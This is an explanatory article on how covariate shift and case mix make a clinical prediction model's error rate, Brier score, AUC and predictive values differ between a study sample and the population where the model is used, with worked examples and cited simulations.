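# Why a model's accuracy in a study sample can differ from its accuracy in the population where it is used, and by how much

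## What does an accuracy figure from a study sample describe?

A prediction model uses facts about a case to predict something not yet known. In medicine, the usual kind is a clinical prediction model. For example, a doctor enters a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and the model returns the probability that the patient will have a heart attack within ten years. Statisticians call these facts the covariates, X, and the thing to predict the outcome, Y. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that such models have traditionally been regression equations and that developers increasingly use machine learning instead. Both kinds are scored the same way.

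A loss measures how wrong one prediction was. For a model that answers yes or no, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a model that gives probabilities, a common loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the model gave a patient a 30% risk of a heart attack, her loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if she has one and 0.3² = 0.09 if she doesn't. The average loss is the mean of these losses over a group of people. It is the error rate for the first kind of loss and the Brier score for the second, and lower is better for both. Many papers call the average loss the "risk", which can be confused with the medical risk that a model predicts.

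Suppose that researchers have run a trial of a heart drug, have followed the participants, and now use their records to score a risk model. A clinic wants to use the model on everyone who walks in. The people the trial's data stand for are the study population (many papers write "source population"), and the clinic's patients are the deployment population ("target population"). What the researchers can compute straight away is

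(1/n) × Σ L(Yᵢ, g(Xᵢ)),

summed over the n trial participants, where g(Xᵢ) is the prediction for participant i and L is the loss. What the clinic wants is the mean of the same L over its own patients. When someone offers the first quantity as the value of the second, it is a naive estimate, a term that Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, also use.

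People often assume, usually without saying so, that a model's accuracy in a study sample will carry over to other populations. According to *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025), the practice of reporting a model's performance rests on this assumption, and research has repeatedly contradicted it. Some cardiovascular risk models lost so much performance in populations with a different rate of disease that using them risked being worse than using no model.

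### One model, two error rates

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, both in the trial and in the clinic. Younger people make up 80% of the trial's participants but only 40% of the clinic's patients. The counts per thousand patients are as follows.

| | Error rate | Trial patients | Trial errors | Clinic patients | Clinic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
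| Younger | 5% | 800 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
| Older | 20% | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The researchers publish an error rate of 8%, and the clinic's staff see 14%. Both figures are correct, and the model performs as well on each kind of patient as it did in the trial. The 8% describes people like the trial's participants, in the proportions in which they joined. Here the naive estimate is optimistic, since it makes the model look better than it is where people use it. It would have been pessimistic if the trial had mostly older patients and the clinic mostly younger ones.

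The gap arose only because the error rate differed by age and the age mix differed between the trial and the clinic. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, introduced the term "prediction error modifier" for a covariate, such as age in this example, with which a given model's average loss varies. Age need not modify the error of another model. A second model that errs on 9% of patients at every age would do worse than the first in the trial, where the first errs on 8%, but better in the clinic, where the first errs on 14%. A developer who chose the model with the lower error in the trial would therefore choose the wrong one for the clinic.

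### Why a held-out test set does not help

Overfitting is a different problem. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the patients used to develop it, so it scores better on them than on new patients from the same population. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) cites a model of muscle injury in elite footballers. Its c-index, which measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), was 0.64 on the development data and 0.59 after a correction for overfitting.

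The standard remedies all score the model on people whose data were not used to fit it. Developers may set aside a test set, or they may cross-validate, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts, fitting on four, scoring on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. These remedies work for overfitting, but all five parts come from the trial and each is about 80% younger people, so the held-out error of 8% is the error for that mix of ages.

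A larger trial doesn't help either. With 1,000 participants, the usual 95% confidence interval around the 8% runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. With 100,000, it runs from about 7.8% to 8.2%. The larger trial estimates the wrong number much more precisely, so a reader who takes the narrow interval as a sign of reliability will be more misled.

Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated an outcome that followed a quadratic curve in a single covariate between 0 and 10, with noise that grew as the covariate grew. Cases with low covariate values were more likely to enter the study. The researchers fitted the correct quadratic equation on half the data and tested it on the other half, so neither overfitting nor a badly chosen equation could be the main cause of a difference in error between the study and the population. Over 10,000 runs, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction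 and outcome) was 22.5 on the held-out study cases, while its true value in the deployment population was 45.8.

If the developers' data represent the people on whom the model will be used, an internal check that carefully corrects for overfitting gives the right accuracy figure. Sperrin and colleagues argue that a separate external study is then unnecessary. Their example is a heart-attack model for one Manchester hospital. That hospital's own patients are the best test of the model, and results from other hospitals add little.

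### Generalisability, transportability and reproducibility

Researchers who work on clinical models use their own terms for these ideas, and use them inconsistently. The oldest distinction is between reproducibility and transportability. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, take it from earlier work by Justice and colleagues. A model is reproducible if it performs well enough in new samples from the same population, which cross-validation can check. It is transportable if it performs well in different but related populations, which requires outside data to check.

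External data can come from patients much like those the model was built on. Debray and colleagues built a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a leg vein) on 1,295 primary care patients and then tested it on three other data sets. To measure how much the patients differed, they fitted a second model to predict which data set a patient came from. For the first external set, also from primary care, this second model reached a c-statistic (the same measure as the c-index) of 0.56, barely better than guessing, so validating on that set was close to repeating the internal validation. The other two sets, one of them from hospital care, differed more, with c-statistics of 0.71 and 0.68.

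The third word, generalisability, has more than one meaning. The most recent review, *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026), uses it when the development population is a non-random part of the deployment population, and uses transportability when the two are wholly separate. For example, if developers built a model of cardiovascular disease on adults in Manchester's hospitals, its performance across all UK hospitals would be a question of generalisability, and its performance among people who visit their family doctor would be a question of transportability. Sperrin and colleagues instead use generalisability for performance across several populations that all matter for the intended use. Epidemiologists who apply the results of studies of causes and treatments to other populations make nearly the same distinction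 as Ploddi and colleagues, except that *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* counts a study population that is "at least partly external" to the target as a case for transportability.

Most of these definitions measure distance from the data used to build the model. A reader of a score needs to know the distance between the people it was measured on and the people the model will be used on. Sperrin and colleagues call this the "validation gap". An external validation can have one as easily as an internal validation because, as Riley and colleagues observe, most external validation studies use whatever data are convenient. External validation is also uncommon. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched publication abstracts by keyword and found that 604 of the 4,354 on clinical prediction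 models in 2025, about 14%, described an attempt at external validation. Van Calster and colleagues titled their paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and Sperrin and colleagues hold that a model can only be "valid for" a named population.

### What researchers know about each population

If the clinic had outcomes for its own patients, it could score the model on them and ignore the trial, but it usually has none. Staff can list their patients' ages and blood pressures today, but they must wait ten years to learn who has a heart attack in that time. Steingrimsson and colleagues add that some outcomes require specialised assessments, and that incomplete follow-up can leave too few events to count. Researchers therefore usually have covariates and outcomes for the study, but only covariates for the deployment population.

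Researchers can obtain the covariates in two ways. One is a nested design, in which the trial sits inside a larger cohort that represents the deployment population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes this cohort as including people who refused to take part and people who were never invited. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study is an example. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) reports that, of the study's 2,099 eligible patients, 780 entered the randomised trial and 1,319 declined. The investigators also followed the decliners, which the design does not require. Among the patients who had surgery, the average age was 51 both inside and outside the trial, but 61% of those in the trial and 74% of the decliners had disease in the upstream part of a coronary artery.

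In a non-nested design, researchers combine the study with a separately drawn sample. Morrison and colleagues evaluated a lung cancer model using outcomes from the National Lung Screening Trial and covariates for Americans eligible for screening from NHANES, a national health survey. This design is more common for prediction models because it needs only two existing data sets.

The study design affects which average researchers can estimate. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019) showed this for treatment effects in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial*, and the same logic applies to average loss. Suppose the clinic's area has 5,000 eligible patients. Of the 1,000 who joined the trial, 80% are younger, and of the 4,000 who did not, 30% are younger, so the whole group is 40% younger, as before. The model's error is 14% over all 5,000 and 15.5% over the 4,000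 non-participants. Researchers can estimate both figures from a nested cohort. They can estimate the 15.5% but not the 14% from the trial plus a separate sample of non-participants, because they don't know what fraction of the non-participants they sampled and so can't tell how much weight to give the participants. Often this doesn't matter, because the model's future patients are a separate group anyway.

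### Covariate shift and the two conditions behind it

The two-group example is a case of covariate shift, meaning that the two populations differ in their mix of covariates (clinicians say "case mix") but not in how the outcome depends on those covariates. The trial's 5% and 20% are therefore also correct for the clinic, and someone who knows the clinic's age mix can average them using that mix as weights.

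This depends on the same-outcome condition, which is that people with the same measured covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. Papers call it conditional exchangeability or conditional transportability. The condition can hold even if the model predicts poorly or uses only some of the covariates. For example, a model may use only age and blood pressure, while the condition holds only once researchers also account for smoking and earlier heart attacks. Matching average outcomes among people with the same covariates is not generally enough, as Steingrimsson and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. If blood pressure among such people averages 130 in both populations but has a standard deviation of 5 points in one and 20 in the other, a model that predicts 130 has a mean squared error of 25 in the first and 400 in the second. For yes-or-no outcomes, matching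 averages is enough because the average determines the whole distribution.

The condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the clinic's older patients are frailer than the trial's, nobody recorded frailty, and the model errs on 30% of them rather than 20%. The clinic's true error is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, but an analyst who adjusts for age alone would still get 14%. No test on the available data can detect this, because it would need the clinic's outcomes, which are missing. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh call the condition uncertain in many applications and controversial in some.

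The other condition is overlap, or positivity, which requires that every kind of patient in the deployment population had some chance of entering the study. The study may also include kinds of patients who are absent from the deployment population. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Researchers cannot learn from it how often a model errs on 75-year-olds, even by reweighting the participants. Overlap concerns only covariates, so researchers can check it in principle, but the check becomes hard when there are many covariates.

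Trials violate overlap by design because their eligibility criteria exclude some people. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend, in many cases, limiting the deployment population to people who meet the trial's criteria. They allow a wider population when investigators can argue that some of the criteria are unrelated to the outcome once the analysis includes the other covariates.

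## When do differences in covariates change a model's error, and in which direction?

If the same-outcome condition and overlap both hold, the trial and the clinic differ only in their mix of patients, and an exact formula gives the gap between the model's error in the trial and its error in the clinic. The sign of the gap depends on which patients the model predicts badly and whether they make up a larger or smaller share of the trial than of the clinic.

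### Prediction error modifiers

The conditional loss l(x) is the model's average loss among cases with covariates x. In the trial and clinic example, l(x) is 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and the same-outcome condition makes these values the same in both places.

Steingrimsson and colleagues define prediction error modifiers using only the study population, as covariates with which a model's average loss varies. Analysts can therefore look for modifiers before anyone has outcomes from the clinic, by checking whether participants' losses vary with covariates such as age and smoking. A modifier need not be an input to the model. Smoking may be a modifier for a model that uses only blood pressure, for instance because the model underestimates smokers' risk.

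Whether a covariate changes a model's error, and in which direction, depends on the loss as well as the model. Suppose a model predicts a 45% risk for younger patients, whose true risk is 10%, and a 20% risk for older patients, whose true risk is 20%. If doctors count a prediction above 50% as a "yes", the model's answer is "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. The Brier score, however, is worse for the younger patients, because their predicted risk is far from their true risk.

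| | Younger | Older | Trial (80% younger) | Clinic (40% younger) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 10% | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The model's error rate and Brier score both vary with age, but in opposite directions. The error rate is lower in the trial than in the clinic, while the Brier score is higher. Both comparisons use the same model and the same patients, so whether a study overstates a model's performance can depend on the measure.

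### The gap as a covariance

The model's average loss in the deployment population is the sum, over all kinds of case, of how common each kind is there times its conditional loss:

deployment loss = Σ p_dep(x) × l(x).

The density ratio is w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_study(x), which says how much more common covariates x are in deployment than in the study. Replacing p_dep(x) with p_study(x) × w(x) gives

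deployment loss = Σ p_study(x) × w(x) × l(x),

which is the study mean of w(X)l(X). Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, get the same result from the joint distribution of covariates and outcomes. The ratio of the two joint distributions splits into a ratio for the covariates and a ratio for the outcomes given the covariates. Under covariate shift the outcome ratio equals 1 and drops out.

The density ratio averages exactly 1 over the study, because p_study(x) × w(x) adds up to the whole deployment population. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. The covariance of w(X) and l(X) in the study is therefore the deployment loss minus the study loss, or

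study loss − deployment loss = −Cov_study(w(X), l(X)).

In the two-group example, younger patients have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older patients a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The mean of weight times loss in the trial is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.14, which is the clinic's error rate. Subtracting the trial's error rate of 0.08 gives a covariance of 0.06, so the trial understates the clinic's error rate by six percentage points.

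If the covariance is positive, the study tends to have too few high-loss cases, and the naive estimate is optimistic. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, warn that the error on new cases may then be much higher than the test error. If the study has too many high-loss cases, the covariance is negative and the naive estimate is pessimistic.

The covariance is zero if the loss is the same for every x, or if the populations have the same mix of covariates, since w is then 1 for everyone. So if a model errs equally often on men and women, its error rate in a trial with 70% men will be the same in a clinic with 50% men, provided nothing else differs.

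The covariance can also be zero when the mix and the loss both vary. Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases, 10% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones. A study has 20% easy, 60% medium and 20% hard cases, and the deployment population has 30%, 40% and 30%. The error rate is 10% in both, because the study has too few hard cases and too few easy ones, and the effects on the error rate cancel. A table that shows large differences between trial participants and other patients therefore doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

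Where overlap fails, w(x) has no finite value. If the trial excluded people over 75, who make up 10% of the clinic's patients, the weights average 0.9 over the trial instead of 1, and the weighted mean covers only the other 90%.

### When the outcomes change as well

Real populations often differ both in their covariates and in how the outcome depends on them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict from demographic facts whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The drop could come from Maryland having more people whose employment is hard to predict, or from people with the same demographic profile having different chances of employment in the two states.

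To separate these causes, Cai and colleagues define a shared mix, which gives most weight to the kinds of case common in both populations. Its density is proportional to p_study × p_dep / (p_study + p_dep). They first move from the study's mix to the shared mix, then switch from the study's outcomes to the deployment population's while holding the shared mix fixed, and finally move from the shared mix to the deployment mix. The change in loss at each step is that step's share of the drop. Unlike the covariance formula, the method requires some outcomes from the deployment population.

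In the two-group example, the shared mix is 64% younger patients, and the trial's error rates of 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones average 10.4% over it. If the model errs on 30% of the clinic's older patients, as in the case of unrecorded frailty, its true error at the clinic is 20%, and the clinic's error rates average 14% over the shared mix. The error therefore rises from 8% in the trial to 10.4%, then to 14%, and then to 20% at the clinic. The change in outcomes accounts for the middle step, which is 3.6 points, and the change in mix accounts for the other two, which total 8.4 points.

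Someone who first adjusted for age, using the trial's error rates, would see the error rise from 8% to 14% and attribute 6 points to the age mix and the other 6 to frailty. Both splits add up to 12 points, and neither is wrong. They differ because the extra older patients can be counted at the trial's error rate or at the clinic's. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between their first and last steps is somewhat arbitrary. A large outcome step suggests that developers need new outcome data or additional covariates. If the first step is large instead, reweighting the old data may be enough.

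### A simulation with a right and a wrong equation

In the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, a correct equation had a mean squared error of 22.5 in the study and 45.8 in the deployment population. The covariate X was uniform between 0 and 10, and the outcome was Y = 1 + X + 0.5X² plus noise. The log-odds that a case came from the study population were 1.5 − 0.3X, so a case with X = 0 had an 82% chance of being in the study and one with X = 10 had an 18% chance. The average X was about 3.9 in the study and 6.1 in deployment, and the density ratio of deployment to study rose from 0.22 at X = 0 to 4.5 at X = 10.

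Each run had 1,000 cases in total from the two populations. The researchers fitted the correct equation, with X and X², and a wrong one, a straight line in X. They fitted each equation twice, once without weights and once with weights that made the study's cases resemble the deployment population.

| Equation | Fitting | Naive estimate | True error in deployment | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
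| Correct | Ordinary | 22.5 | 45.8 | 23.3 |
| Correct | Weighted | 22.8 | 46.2 | 23.4 |
| Straight line | Ordinary | 34.5 | 66.3 | 31.8 |
| Straight line | Weighted | 43.6 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

All four naive estimates understate the true error, by very different amounts. Weighting the squared errors of the test cases, which a later section covers, gave estimates of 45.8, 46.2, 66.3 and 57.9, almost exactly the true values.

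The gap is smallest for the weighted straight line. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere. The ordinary fit is close to the curve at low X, where most study cases lie, but does badly at high X, where most deployment cases lie. The weighted fit is less accurate at low X and more accurate at high X, so its loss covaries less with the density ratio. X is therefore a weaker modifier for the weighted line than for the ordinary one.

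If the participation rule had been reversed, with log-odds of −1.5 + 0.3X, the two populations would have been swapped, and the correct equation's score would have been pessimistic by about as much as it was optimistic under the original rule.

### Why a correct model is affected too

It may seem odd that the correct equation misses by 23 points, when it is equally correct in both populations. For squared error, the conditional loss has two parts:

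l(x) = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − g(x))².

A model's expected squared error at a given x is the sum of two parts. The first is noise, the variance of outcomes among cases with the same x, which no model that uses only these covariates can remove. The second is the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome for that x, which is zero when the prediction equals that average.

In the simulation, the noise grew with X. The paper writes it as N(0, X), which usually means a variance of X, but the reported errors fit a standard deviation of X, and so a variance of X². The average of X² is 22.0 in the study and 44.6 in the deployment population, so even a model that matched the true curve exactly would have had those errors. Estimating the curve from about 250 study cases added only about 0.5 to the error in the study and 1.2 in deployment, so nearly the whole gap for the correct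 equation comes from the noise.

If a model is correct and the noise variance is the same for every case, its error in a large study is close to its error in the deployment population, however much the covariates differ. Feng and Tian work through a linear example with noise variance σ². When the model is fitted on n study cases, its error in the deployment population is σ² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

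Assuming that noise is equally large for everyone is reasonable for some measurements, but hardly ever for yes-or-no outcomes. If a patient's true risk is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a risk of 5% and 0.25 for a risk of 50%. A model that predicted everyone's exact risk would therefore have a worse Brier score in a population where risks are closer to 50%.

Morrison and colleagues simulated a case of this kind. They drew ten correlated covariates and used the same formula, based on the first three and their squares, for the chance of being in the study and the chance of the outcome. Both chances were always at least 40% and approached 100% for people with extreme covariates. The study therefore had too many people whose outcome was almost certain and too few whose chance of the outcome was close to 50%. The model under test was also misspecified because it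 left out the squares. Over 1,000 runs, the naive Brier score was 12% too low, making the model look more accurate than it was.

The two parts of the loss also explain why equal average outcomes were not enough in the earlier blood pressure example. Equal averages make the second part the same, but the first can still differ. Weighting by the density ratio can't correct this, because the weights change only the mix of covariates.

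Some theoretical work assumes only that the average outcome given the covariates is the same in both populations. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), for example, makes this assumption and notes that it is weaker than classical covariate shift. The paper studies excess risk, which is how much worse a model does than the best model of its class in the same population. With squared error, noise in the outcome contributes equally to both models' errors, so it cancels in the comparison. Researchers can therefore compare two models under a weaker assumption than they would need to estimate the error of either one.

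### Choosing the wrong model

The cancellation helps, but a comparison between two models can still be wrong. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) suggests treating the difference between the two models' losses as the loss to estimate. The covariance formula then applies to that difference, and the ranking in the study is wrong when the covariance is large enough to change the sign of the average difference.

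In the simulation, the ranking of the two straight lines reversed between the study and deployment. The ordinary line's error was 9.1 lower than the weighted line's in the study (34.5 against 43.6) but 8.3 higher in deployment (66.3 against 58.0). The correct equation had a lower error than both lines in both populations because it was closer to the truth at almost every X. A model that is better for every kind of case is better in any mix of cases. Rankings can change when each model does better on a different kind of case, as the ordinary and weighted lines do.

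Developers often use cross-validation to choose between equations and to set tuning parameters, such as how strongly to penalise a model for complexity. According to *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016), the more the study and deployment populations differ, the further apart their best settings are. A developer who tunes on study data may therefore end up with a worse model for the deployment population.

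Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that when the equation is wrong and there is enough data, the best weight for each case when fitting is the density ratio. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between the density ratio and equal weights. When the equation is correct, it is best not to weight, because the true equation gives the best average fit at each x and so remains the best whatever the mix of x. Weighting then only makes the estimates noisier. In the simulation, weighting cut the straight line's true error from 66.3 to 58.0 but slightly raised the correct equation's, from 45.8 to 46.2.

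The usual compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), but the developer must then choose λ. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each held-out case's loss by its density ratio before averaging, which gives a way to compare values of λ. They proved that, when each case is held out in turn, the result equals, on average, the deployment loss of a model trained on one case fewer. The proof holds for any loss and any kind of model but requires the true density ratio.

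In their main test, they fitted a straight line to an outcome that followed a wavy curve. The 150 study cases centred on a covariate value of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the deployment cases centred on 2. Over 1,000 runs, the deployment error was 0.069 with the best possible λ, 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose λ, and 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation did. Noise alone contributed 0.0625, so the weighted method came close to the lowest possible error. In a classification test with 500 cases, the error rates were 9.0%, 10.8% and 13.2%, in the same order. Estimating the density ratio from data, instead of using the true one, made little difference in either test.

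These tests were designed to be hard for ordinary cross-validation, because the deployment cases lay at the edge of the study data. The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of recordings from five people who operated a computer through electrodes on the scalp. Brain signals in this setting drift between the training session and later use. Weighted cross-validation led to a lower error rate than ordinary cross-validation in three sets and the same error rate in the other 11. The largest improvement was 1.3 percentage points, or fewer than two trials in a test set of 112.

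A weighted error estimate that is right on average can still be far off in one small sample. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) found that weighted estimates can be skewed when samples are small. Suppose a developer holds out ten patients from the trial. About 11% of the time, none of them is older, and the weighted error rate averages 2.5%, while the clinic's error rate is 14%. About 3% of the time, five of the ten are older, and the weighted error rate averages 31%. If the developer tests each model on a different sample, one model may look best because its sample had no hard cases.

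*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes ordinary cross-validation on study data as biased under covariate shift, and warns that settings chosen this way can leave a model overconfident on the new population. It still tunes every method on study data only, because a developer has no other data before deployment. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) treats the choice of λ as a trade-off between correcting for the shift and keeping a few large weights from dominating the estimate. The best value depends on the size of the shift, the noise and how wrong the equation is, and a developer seldom knows any of these in advance.

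## Why do AUC, sensitivity, predictive values and the Brier score move by different amounts?

In one example above, a model had a lower error rate in the trial than in the clinic but a worse Brier score. Researchers who validate a model usually report several other measures too, and each measure averages over a different set of people. A single difference in case mix can therefore make some measures better in the study than in the population where the model is used, make others worse, and leave the rest unchanged.

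Some measures need a threshold. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, and call these patients flagged.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who don't have it.

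The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. It needs no threshold, and for yes-or-no outcomes it is the same as the c-statistic.

A model is calibrated if 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome, 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20% have it, and so on. Halving every risk that a calibrated model predicts doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUC, but the model then understates everyone's risk.

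Suppose a clinic's patients have risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. Researchers test it on volunteers whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 50%, because sicker patients couldn't travel to the study site.

| Measure | Averages over | Study | Clinic | Study figure is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | everyone | 0.17 | 0.17 | correct |
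| Calibration | people with the same predicted risk | perfect | perfect | correct |
| AUC | pairs, one with the outcome and one without | 0.72 | 0.83 | pessimistic |
| Sensitivity | people with the outcome | 0.75 | 0.94 | pessimistic |
| Specificity | people without the outcome | 0.58 | 0.44 | optimistic |
| Positive predictive value | flagged people | 0.38 | 0.63 | pessimistic |
| Negative predictive value | unflagged people | 0.88 | 0.88 | correct |

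In the clinic, most people with the outcome have risks well above the threshold. The study includes no one with risks that high, so its sensitivity is too low. People without the outcome have lower risks in the study than in the clinic, so a larger share of them fall below the threshold and specificity is too high. People below the threshold have risks from 0 to 25% in both places, so the negative predictive value doesn't change.

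The Brier score is the same in the volunteers and the population only by coincidence. The expected loss at a risk of r is r(1 − r), which is the same at 70% as at 30%, so the missing people in the upper half of the risk range were no harder to predict than those in the lower half. If the volunteers' risks had run only from 0 to 25%, their Brier score would have been 0.10. The covariance formula from the previous section applies directly to the Brier score because it is a mean over everyone, but it applies to sensitivity only within the group who have the outcome.

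### AUC and the spread of risk

Suppose the researchers run a trial that enrols only patients whose risk is between 25% and 75%, because doctors already know what to do with the others. The clinic's patients still have risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the model still predicts everyone's risk exactly.

In the clinic, a share r of the people with risk r have the outcome. The density of risks is therefore 2r among people with the outcome and 2(1 − r) among people without it. Someone who has the outcome and a risk of r ranks above a share 2r − r² of the people without it. Averaging over everyone with the outcome gives

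AUC = ∫ 2r(2r − r²) dr = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6,

with r running from 0 to 1. The Brier score is the mean of r(1 − r), or 1/6. The same steps for risks between 0.25 and 0.75 give an AUC of 2/3 and a Brier score of 0.229. The trial makes the model look worse on both measures, although every prediction is as good as before. In the clinic, the average risk is 67% among people with the outcome and 33% among people without it. In the trial these averages are 54% and 46%, so the two groups are much harder to tell apart.

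Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derived a general formula for a calibrated model whose risks are spread evenly from a to b with mean m:

AUC = 1/2 + (b − a) / (12 × m × (1 − m)).

The AUC grows in proportion to the width of the spread in risks, but it also depends on the mean risk. For the same width, the AUC is 0.668 if risks run from 0 to 2% and 0.507 if they run from 49% to 51%. A person at 2% has twice the average risk in the first population, whereas a person at 51% is close to the average in the second. Stern suggests reading the AUC as a measure of how widely the risks vary when comparing risk models.

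The Brier score ranks these two populations in the same order but for a different reason. It is about 0.0099 for the low-risk population and 0.25 for the other. A model that gave everyone in the low-risk population a predicted risk of 1% would also score 0.0099, so a very low Brier score may show only that the outcome is rare.

### Predictive values and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of people who have the outcome. Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity and specificity of both 0.9. Researchers evaluate it in a group with a prevalence of 50%, and a clinic then uses it on patients with a prevalence of 5%.

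| Per 1,000 people | Study, 50% prevalence | Clinic, 5% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the disease, flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Have the disease, not flagged | 50 | 5 |
| No disease, flagged | 50 | 95 |
| No disease, not flagged | 450 | 855 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Nine in ten people the model flags in the study have the disease, compared with about one in three in the clinic. The negative predictive value is higher in the clinic. The error rate is 10% in both places, so comparing accuracy alone would miss both differences.

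Researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately often set the prevalence at 50%. Because they choose the prevalence, the predictive values don't describe any real group of patients. Readers who trust the sensitivity and specificity can still calculate the clinic's predictive values from its own prevalence, as the table does.

### Sensitivity and specificity vary too

Sensitivity and specificity, which the table treated as fixed properties of the test, are also averages over patients, so they depend on who is tested. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 86% in a study where 80% of the cancers are advanced, but 59% at a screening clinic where 20% are. Its specificity may be 98% in healthy volunteers but only 80% in people who have another illness with similar symptoms, and these are the people doctors want to test.

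Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. Citizendium's *Spectrum bias*, which cites a 1978 paper on it by Ransohoff and Feinstein, lists the carcinoembryonic antigen test (a blood test for a cancer marker) and urinary dipstick tests among those whose early figures were too high. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, studies that sample sick and healthy people separately tend to include people whose true status is more clear-cut than in practice.

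Recruiting only people with clearly low or high risks moves scores in the opposite direction from the trial that enrolled only uncertain cases. If a study includes only people with risks below 25% or above 75%, and the model's predicted risks are exactly right as before, the AUC is 0.92 and the Brier score is 0.104, compared with 0.83 and 0.167 in the clinic. To judge whether a study's AUC is likely to be too high or too low, a reader needs to know whether the study left out the easy cases or the hard ones.

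### Which quantities carry over?

A clinic that knows its own prevalence but has no outcomes for individual patients must assume that some measures of the model's accuracy are the same as in the study, usually either the predictive values or sensitivity and specificity.

Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that which measures change depends on whether a model predicts from causes or from effects. Age and cholesterol are causes of a later heart attack. If two populations differ only in these causes, people with the same age and cholesterol have the same risk in both, so the predicted risks remain right but the AUC changes. A diagnostic model usually predicts a disease from its effects, such as chest pain. If two populations differ only in how common the disease is, sick people have the same symptoms in both, and so do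 healthy people. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC then stay the same, but the predicted risks become wrong.

In van Amsterdam's simulated diagnosis, a test score averages one standard deviation higher in people with the disease than in people without it. The prevalence is 20% in a screening setting, one third at a family doctor and one half in a hospital, but the AUC is 0.76 in all three. A score halfway between the two averages is uninformative, so a patient with that score has a risk equal to the prevalence. A model fitted in the screening setting gives this patient a risk of 20% in the hospital, where the true risk is 50%.

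Van Amsterdam checked the theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. For each validation, he calculated how much the AUC had changed from the original study, relative to its distance above 0.5. The variance of these changes was about 8.2 times as large for models that predict future outcomes as for diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The data included no usable calibration figures, so he could test only the part of the theory about AUC. Many diagnostic models also use causes of the disease, such as age, as predictors, and van Amsterdam notes that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

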